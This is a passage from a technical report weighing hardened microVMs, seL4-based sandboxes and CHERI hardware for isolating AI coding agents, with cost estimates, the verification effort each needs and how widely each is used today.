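The most ambitious results come from a Cambridge report, *Efficient linkage-based compartmentalization on CHERI*. Gao, Baldwin and colleagues ran large programs such as Chromium with more than 500 compartments per process, and a desktop system with more than 10,000 in total. Of the thousands of programs they tested, only the V8 JavaScript engine needed source code changes. The abstract describes the method as efficient but gives no timings. The university expected to release the full report by November 15, 2026.

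### A 13-minute coding task

Whether any of these costs matter depends on what else the agent is doing. Consider a task with these assumed figures:

- The agent makes 100 tool calls and waits 5 seconds for the model each time, or 500 seconds in total.
- Builds and tests take another 300 seconds on eight cores.
- The tools make 30 million system calls. The guest's Linux handles nearly all of them, and 300,000 lead to a message to a broker.

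Without any sandbox, the task takes 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. The extra time is roughly

N × s + K × m + c × W

where N is the number of sandboxes, s the time to start one, K the number of messages, m the time per message, W the time spent on builds and tests, and c the fraction by which they slow down. The start-up times below are the rough figures from Wang and Zheng given earlier. A message in this design also passes through the guest's monitor, so the table allows ten times seL4's basic round trip. The 5 percent for the Linux guest is a guess.

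| Choice | Calculation | Added time |
|---|---|---|
| One microVM for the whole task | 1 × 0.1 s | 0.1 s |
| New microVM for each tool call | 100 × 0.1 s | 10 s |
| New gVisor sandbox for each tool call | 100 × 0.2 s | 20 s |
| New container for each tool call | 100 × 0.3 s | 30 s |
| seL4 messages | 300,000 × 3.3 µs | 1 s |
| Linux guest | 5% of 300 s | 15 s |
| CHERI, optimized chip | 3% of 300 s | 9 s |
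| CHERI, Morello as built | 28% of 300 s | 84 s |
| One core instead of eight | 7 × 300 s | Up to 2,100 s |

A user would probably not notice an extra 15 or 20 seconds spread over 13 minutes. Morello's 84 seconds would be noticeable, and a compiler might slow down more than the SPECint average because it uses many pointers. CHERI would add much less time if the operator used it only for the brokers, where the earlier design needs it most.

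The restriction to one core matters far more than anything else in the table. If the build divides perfectly among eight cores, moving it to one would lengthen the whole task from 13 minutes to 48. An operator can avoid this with the multicore version of seL4, but the main drawback is losing the proofs. Its lock would add only about half a second to the 300,000 messages, even if it slowed every part of them by 50 percent.

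The kernel's speed would matter more without the Linux guest. If each of the 30 million system calls became a message to a separate server, the messages would take about 10 seconds on seL4 and 80 on Zircon. The added time compared with Linux would be smaller, because Linux system calls take time too.

A faster model would also make the overheads more noticeable. Wang and Zheng expect agents to run dozens of commands per minute and consider a container's start-up delay noticeable at that rate. At 40 commands per minute, starting a new container for each command would take 12 seconds of every minute. Their own tool, Sandlock, would take about a quarter of a second. It also ran Redis without a measurable slowdown. An operator can get most of the same benefit from a slower sandbox by keeping it open for the whole task.

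### Thousands of sandboxes on one server

A cloud company that starts a new sandbox for every small piece of code can't spread the start-up cost over a long task. Suppose each piece runs for 50 milliseconds on a server with 64 cores, and starting a sandbox keeps a core busy the whole time:

| Sandbox | Start-up | Share of processor time doing useful work | Pieces of code per second |
|---|---|---|---|
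| Sandlock | 6 ms | 89% | 1,140 |
| Firecracker microVM | 100 ms | 33% | 430 |
| Container | 300 ms | 14% | 180 |

These figures somewhat exaggerate the differences, because part of each start-up is spent waiting, and other sandboxes can use the core during that time. The company can also prepare sandboxes in advance, but that uses more memory. If 5,000 small Linux guests use 70 MiB each, they take up about 340 GiB before anyone loads a compiler. At 12 MiB each, they would need about 60 GiB, but a guest that small has few of the tools an agent needs.

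CHERI's extra memory use could also become expensive here, though a user with one agent might never notice it. If memory limits how many sandboxes fit on a server and each one grows by 66 percent, the company can run only 60 percent as many. Most programs would grow less, since 66 percent was the worst database result.

On the other hand, the restriction to one core matters much less. Code that runs for 50 milliseconds rarely needs eight cores, so a multikernel could give each core its own set of small guests and use all of the server's cores. CHERI compartments could also save memory, because thousands of them can share one kernel and one address space. They would suit code from developers who trust each other, but CheriBSD's compartments aren't yet strong enough to separate hostile agents.

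## How much engineering would it take, and what can be had today?

An operator can move agents into hardened microVMs within weeks. A sandbox based on seL4 would probably take a specialist team a year or more to build. seL4 and its proofs are free to use, so most of the remaining work is in the drivers, brokers and tools around the kernel. No company sells a server with a CHERI processor.

### The price of a proof

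According to Heiser, the first correctness proof for seL4 took 11 person-years, plus work on tools that other projects could reuse. At an assumed $250,000 per person-year, that is just under $3 million, or about $320 for each of the 8,500 lines of C. Heiser says traditional high-assurance development costs at least as much and guarantees nothing. Still, he thinks only code that many systems share can justify the expense.

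Since the effort grows with the square of the specification's size n, splitting a program into k equal modules could reduce it from n² to

k × (n/k)² = n²/k

Verifying a package broker and a repository broker separately might therefore take half the effort of verifying one program that does both jobs. Heiser calls this calculation highly optimistic, because the modules' specifications usually add up to more than the original program's specification. Splitting also doesn't help with seL4, whose functions depend on each other too closely to separate.

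Keeping proofs current takes more work, though how much is hard to quantify. A change to verified code can break any proof that relied on the old version. Rob Sison's work on time protection, the defense against timing channels, used to break many of seL4's existing correctness proofs. In a 2026 abstract published by the seL4 Foundation, he reports that his team removed the main cause only by rethinking how to verify part of time protection. New features can also remain unverified for years. In 2018, Heiser's group published its design for limiting a program's processor time, and it expects the design to be fully verified in 2027.

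There is only one seL4 kernel to verify, but every type of network card and disk controller needs its own driver, so verifying a driver has to take much less work. *Will we ever have truly secure operating systems?* (Heiser, 2025) attributes part of the effort of verifying seL4 to C, whose rules are complex and ambiguous. Heiser's group has designed Pancake, a simpler language for drivers. The programmer adds notes about what each part of the driver should do, and an automatic prover checks the code against them. The group has verified a fast Ethernet driver this way.

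A driver proof also needs an accurate description of the device. When the company Galois verified an existing C driver for a system already in use, it had to work out the device's behavior from its datasheet. Liam Murphy, who works on driver proofs in Heiser's group, warns that datasheets are often wrong or incomplete. He instead extracts the description from the hardware's design files, which works only if the manufacturer shares them.

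### Can AI write the proofs?

AI is well suited to writing proofs because a proof checker rejects any invalid step, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote them. If models can write most of the proof and repair it after each change, verification could take much less engineering work.

Speakers at the 2026 seL4 summit described early work of this kind. John Hatcliff of Kansas State University presented agents that develop seL4-based systems using the HAMR toolset. The agents write a model of the system, the components' code, and contracts that state what each component requires and guarantees. They also run the tests and verification tools. People choose the properties and audit the results at set points. Martin Dehnel-Wild of Kry10, which sells an operating system based on seL4, argued that AI is "rapidly lowering the barrier to entry".

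Neither abstract includes a figure for the time saved. Both concern systems built on top of the kernel, so they are weak evidence about how much work a proof like seL4's would take today.

Cheaper proofs would probably matter more for brokers than for the kernel. Every seL4 system can share the kernel's proof, but an operator's brokers are often specific to its services, and few operators would pay $320 per line to verify them.

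AI can't take over the whole job, because someone still has to decide what the code should do. If a model writes both a broker and its specification, it may leave out the rule that a login key must never appear in a reply. The checker would then accept a correct proof that the broker meets the specification, even if the broker could leak the key. An operator who uses AI to verify the software that contains other AI agents should have people read the specification, which is much shorter than the proof.

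### Why so few people have built on seL4

seL4's developers expected other people to build the missing operating system around their kernel. In his 2025 keynote, Heiser says bluntly that this didn't happen. Designing a good system on seL4 requires expertise that is rare outside his own group, and he admits that the group contributed some poor designs too. He also blames an "arcane build system". Most successful projects either worked closely with seL4's creators or hired several graduates of their university.

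Heiser now considers this barrier largely gone, because developers can start from Kry10's system or from LionsOS. He leads the work on LionsOS, so his optimism isn't surprising, but its drivers do seem much easier to write. For one Ethernet controller, the LionsOS driver, written by a second-year student, has 569 lines, while the Linux driver has 4,775. Heiser's other counts differ somewhat, but the LionsOS driver is always several times shorter, partly because LionsOS leaves tasks such as sharing the device among programs to separate components, which are also small.

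A more basic problem is that seL4's startup code doesn't suit servers, according to Daniel Schwyn of Neutrality, a company developing a hypervisor on seL4. On x86, seL4 expects the processor to start in an older 32-bit mode, but the firmware of modern servers leaves it in 64-bit mode. On Arm, seL4 needs to know the memory layout when developers compile it, but an Arm server reports the layout only when it starts. Schwyn proposes handling both problems in a separate program that runs before the kernel. This isn't difficult in principle, but the need for it shows how little people have used seL4 on servers, where most agents would run.

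The current deployments are mainly in vehicles, defense and communications:

- The Chinese carmaker NIO has used seL4 in mass-produced electric cars since the ONVO L60 in 2024.
- MEP uses it in SureVoice, a system for communication between aircraft and the ground.
- Several countries' armed forces use a secure communication device based on it.
- MIT Lincoln Laboratory has built a satellite operating system on it, and DornerWorks is adding virtual machines so that satellite makers can move old software across gradually.
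- The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has worked with seL4 for ten years and has helped to build products on it.

More than 275 million cars contain QNX, a commercial microkernel without a comparable proof. Carmakers evidently accept microkernels, but most haven't required a proof before buying one.

### Moving programs to CHERI

Most applications need few changes to run as pure-capability code. The desktop study by Watson and colleagues changed about 0.026 percent of roughly 6 million lines, or some 1,600 lines. Malenko (2026), in *CHERI Insights*, gives higher figures for other software:

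| Software | Share of code changed |
|---|---|
| X11, Qt and KDE desktop software | 0.026% |
| Typical applications | About 0.1% |
| Nginx web server | 0.1–0.5% |
| FreeBSD operating system | 1–2% |

Malenko promotes CHERI for the CHERI Alliance, but her figures fit the expected pattern of more changes in software closer to the hardware.

A common problem is code that stores a pointer in an ordinary integer variable and later turns it back into a pointer. On CHERI the resulting pointer has no tag, so the program crashes when it tries to use that pointer. Programmers can often fix this by changing the variable's type, but they have to find the variable first, and the compiler doesn't catch every case.

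Kernels are harder because they handle memory in ways that applications don't. A kernel has to keep the tags when it saves a suspended program's registers or moves its memory to disk. It also has to remove them when it copies data between programs that shouldn't exchange capabilities.

Memory allocators have a different problem. When a program frees a block of memory, the allocator often needs to read its own records next to the block, which are outside the block's bounds. The allocator therefore has to keep a wider capability and find the right one each time.

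Just-in-time compilers, which translate a program into machine code while it runs, are harder still. Recompiling such a compiler doesn't change the instructions it produces, so someone has to rewrite the part that generates them. These compilers also often store information in the unused bits of a pointer. Coding agents depend on just-in-time compilers whenever they run JavaScript tools.

The share of changed lines doesn't include the time people spend learning the system or waiting for missing tools. *Biting the CHERI bullet* (Faily, 2025) followed 15 teams that moved defense software to Morello over 12 months. Some found the code changes trivial, but teams also ran into missing utilities, an unstable platform and libraries that nobody had adapted yet.

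CheriBSD's developers also have to carry their changes over to each new FreeBSD release, because CheriBSD is still a separate version. Capabilities Limited has UK funding for a 22-month project to merge CHERI support into FreeBSD itself.

### What CHERI hardware exists

The CHERI Alliance's *CHERI Products* lists several released processors and boards, but none for servers, and no company appears to have announced a server-class CHERI processor.

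| Hardware | What it is | Could it run a coding agent's tools? |
|---|---|---|
| Morello | Arm's 64-bit research prototype | Yes, once someone adapts them |
| X730 | Codasip's 64-bit processor design, for chipmakers to license | Yes, but slowly |
| ICENI | SCI Semiconductor's microcontroller | No |
| Sonata | lowRISC's development board for CHERIoT software | No |

Arm based Morello on a core that cloud companies use widely, so CHERI doesn't rule out a fast server chip. But Arm built Morello for research and hasn't announced a commercial successor.

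The X730 is the closest thing to a product that could run Linux. It executes instructions in order, which makes it simpler and slower than a server core. According to CHERI Alliance's *X730* (2026), Codasip spent more than 40 person-years checking the design with proofs and simulation, almost four times the effort of seL4's first proof. The engineers found and fixed some flaws, including a bounds check that came too late during speculative execution. A server core speculates much more, so it would presumably take even more work to check.

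Microcontrollers are further along. In March 2026, CHERIoT's *ICENI on a development board* (2026) announced the first CHERIoT chip, which runs at up to 250 MHz. The chip's maker planned to begin mass production this year and raised £5 million in September to expand production (Today's Startup News, *SCI Semiconductor Raises £5M as Its Memory-Safe Chip Goes From Concept*, 2026). EnSilica (2025) has licensed a CHERI core from Codasip for another general-purpose chip.

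CHERI may enter servers first through a small security chip. The next version of OpenTitan, an open-source design for such a chip, will support CHERI, according to the CHERI Alliance's *AI Doesn’t Need a Kill Switch. It Needs Boundaries*. The chip serves as a "root of trust", which typically checks that a machine starts with genuine software. CHERI would protect the chip's own code, but the agent and the kernel would still run on an ordinary processor.

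The RISC-V standard is late. RISC-V International's *CHERI Ratification Plan* scheduled technical approval for August 2025, but the standard was still a draft in late May 2026. Reviewers had asked for substantial changes. RISC-V International's *Notable changes in the RISC-V CHERI specification since v0.9.7.1* describes new binary codes for the CHERI instructions. The X730 follows an earlier draft, so programs compiled for it would need recompiling for processors that follow the new one. Companies have good reason to wait for the final version before spending money on a large chip.

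### Public money and European law

The UK government now wants companies to use CHERI and announced another £21 million for it in November 2025, according to the CHERI Research Centre. *CHERI Secure by Design Managed Deployment Programme* (Ravishankar, 2026) describes part of the government's effort, a deployment program run by the consultancy PA. PA tries to combine demand from several industries so that chipmakers can expect enough customers.

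The government also funded a study of who uses CHERI, described in Finney's *CHERI Adoption Programme* (2026). The CHERI Alliance's *CHERI Adoption* summarizes the results for early 2026. Most organizations are still evaluating CHERI, building prototypes or running small pilots. Software is maturing faster than hardware, and most users still work with programmable chips, prototypes or early microcontrollers. The obstacles include shortages of production chips and skilled people, and weak commercial demand. These findings are more believable because the alliance exists to promote CHERI and still reports such modest progress. In interim results, Finney listed chips that can run Linux among the most important gaps.

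Weak demand and missing products reinforce each other. A panel at the seL4 summit discussed the same problem in formal verification: regulators won't require a technology until it is mature, and companies won't pay to develop it until there is a market.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act might help with this. It sets security requirements for hardware and software products sold in the EU and applies in full from December 2027. Companies can show that they comply by following official standards, one of which covers operating systems. June Andronick of Proofcraft reports that drafts of this standard originally didn't mention formal verification, so a verified kernel would have needed additional, weaker evidence, such as a scan of its source code for memory errors. The drafters have accepted her proposals to recognize proofs of correctness, integrity and confidentiality, but the standard isn't finished.

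This removes a penalty for using seL4 but doesn't require anyone to use it. CHERI probably also helps companies comply, as Malenko argues, but so would several cheaper measures. The act is aimed at products, so it will put more pressure on device makers than on companies that run agents on their own servers. The CHERI Research Centre is helping write a separate European standard that defines levels of memory safety. A cloud customer could then ask for a particular level in a contract, which is difficult while every vendor defines memory safety differently.

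### Three routes for an operator

The times in this table are rough estimates for a company that already runs coding agents.

| Route | Work | Time | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harden microVMs | Remove devices, credentials and network access; add brokers; patch quickly | Weeks | Much less code open to attack, but the host's Linux kernel often remains trusted |
| Put a verified layer under Linux guests | Rent a verified hypervisor, or build a sandbox on seL4 | Days to rent; one to two years to build | A break-out from the guest's kernel meets a small layer with proofs |
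| Wait for CHERI servers | Adapt brokers and test them now; buy hardware later | Probably not before 2030 | Most memory errors cause a crash instead of a takeover |

Nearly every operator should start by **hardening microVMs**, because the agent's tools work in them unchanged. Most of the effort goes into the brokers, since someone has to list the services the agent needs and decide which requests to refuse. The operator also has to install security updates quickly for as long as the agents run.

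The cheapest way to **put a verified layer under Linux guests** is to rent a server with AWS's Nitro Isolation Engine. The operator gets proofs about the separation between virtual machines without hiring a specialist, but still has to build the brokers and control the network by other means.

A company that builds its own sandbox on seL4 gets much finer control. It would need a supported 64-bit Arm machine, drivers for its network card and disk, a launcher, and a broker for each service. A team of five might build this in one to two years if at least one member already knows seL4 well. The team could save time by reusing Linux drivers, although these would be slower and larger than native ones. The sandbox would suit a company with very sensitive data and a few types of agent, but would be less suitable for a large cloud company until the developers verify a multicore version and solve the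 startup problems.

A smaller step is to leave the agents in microVMs and move only the brokers to seL4. Alexander Weidinger of Fraunhofer AISEC, a German research institute, has been adapting seL4 to run inside the encrypted virtual machines that many clouds offer on AMD processors. This would replace the broker's Linux system with a much smaller one. However, seL4's security proofs don't cover x86 processors like AMD's.

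**Waiting for CHERI servers** would take an unknown amount of time, because nobody has announced a suitable chip. A manufacturer would first want a stable standard, then have to adapt a fast core, check it and produce it. Cloud companies would then have to install it. All of this seems unlikely to be done by the end of the decade unless a large customer orders such chips.

While they wait, developers can already compile a broker for CHERI and run it in a free emulator. The emulated processor's checks will reveal memory errors that ordinary tests miss, and fixing these makes the broker safer on any machine. If they also write each broker as a small separate program, they can put it behind a microVM now and move it to seL4 or a CHERI server later without starting again.
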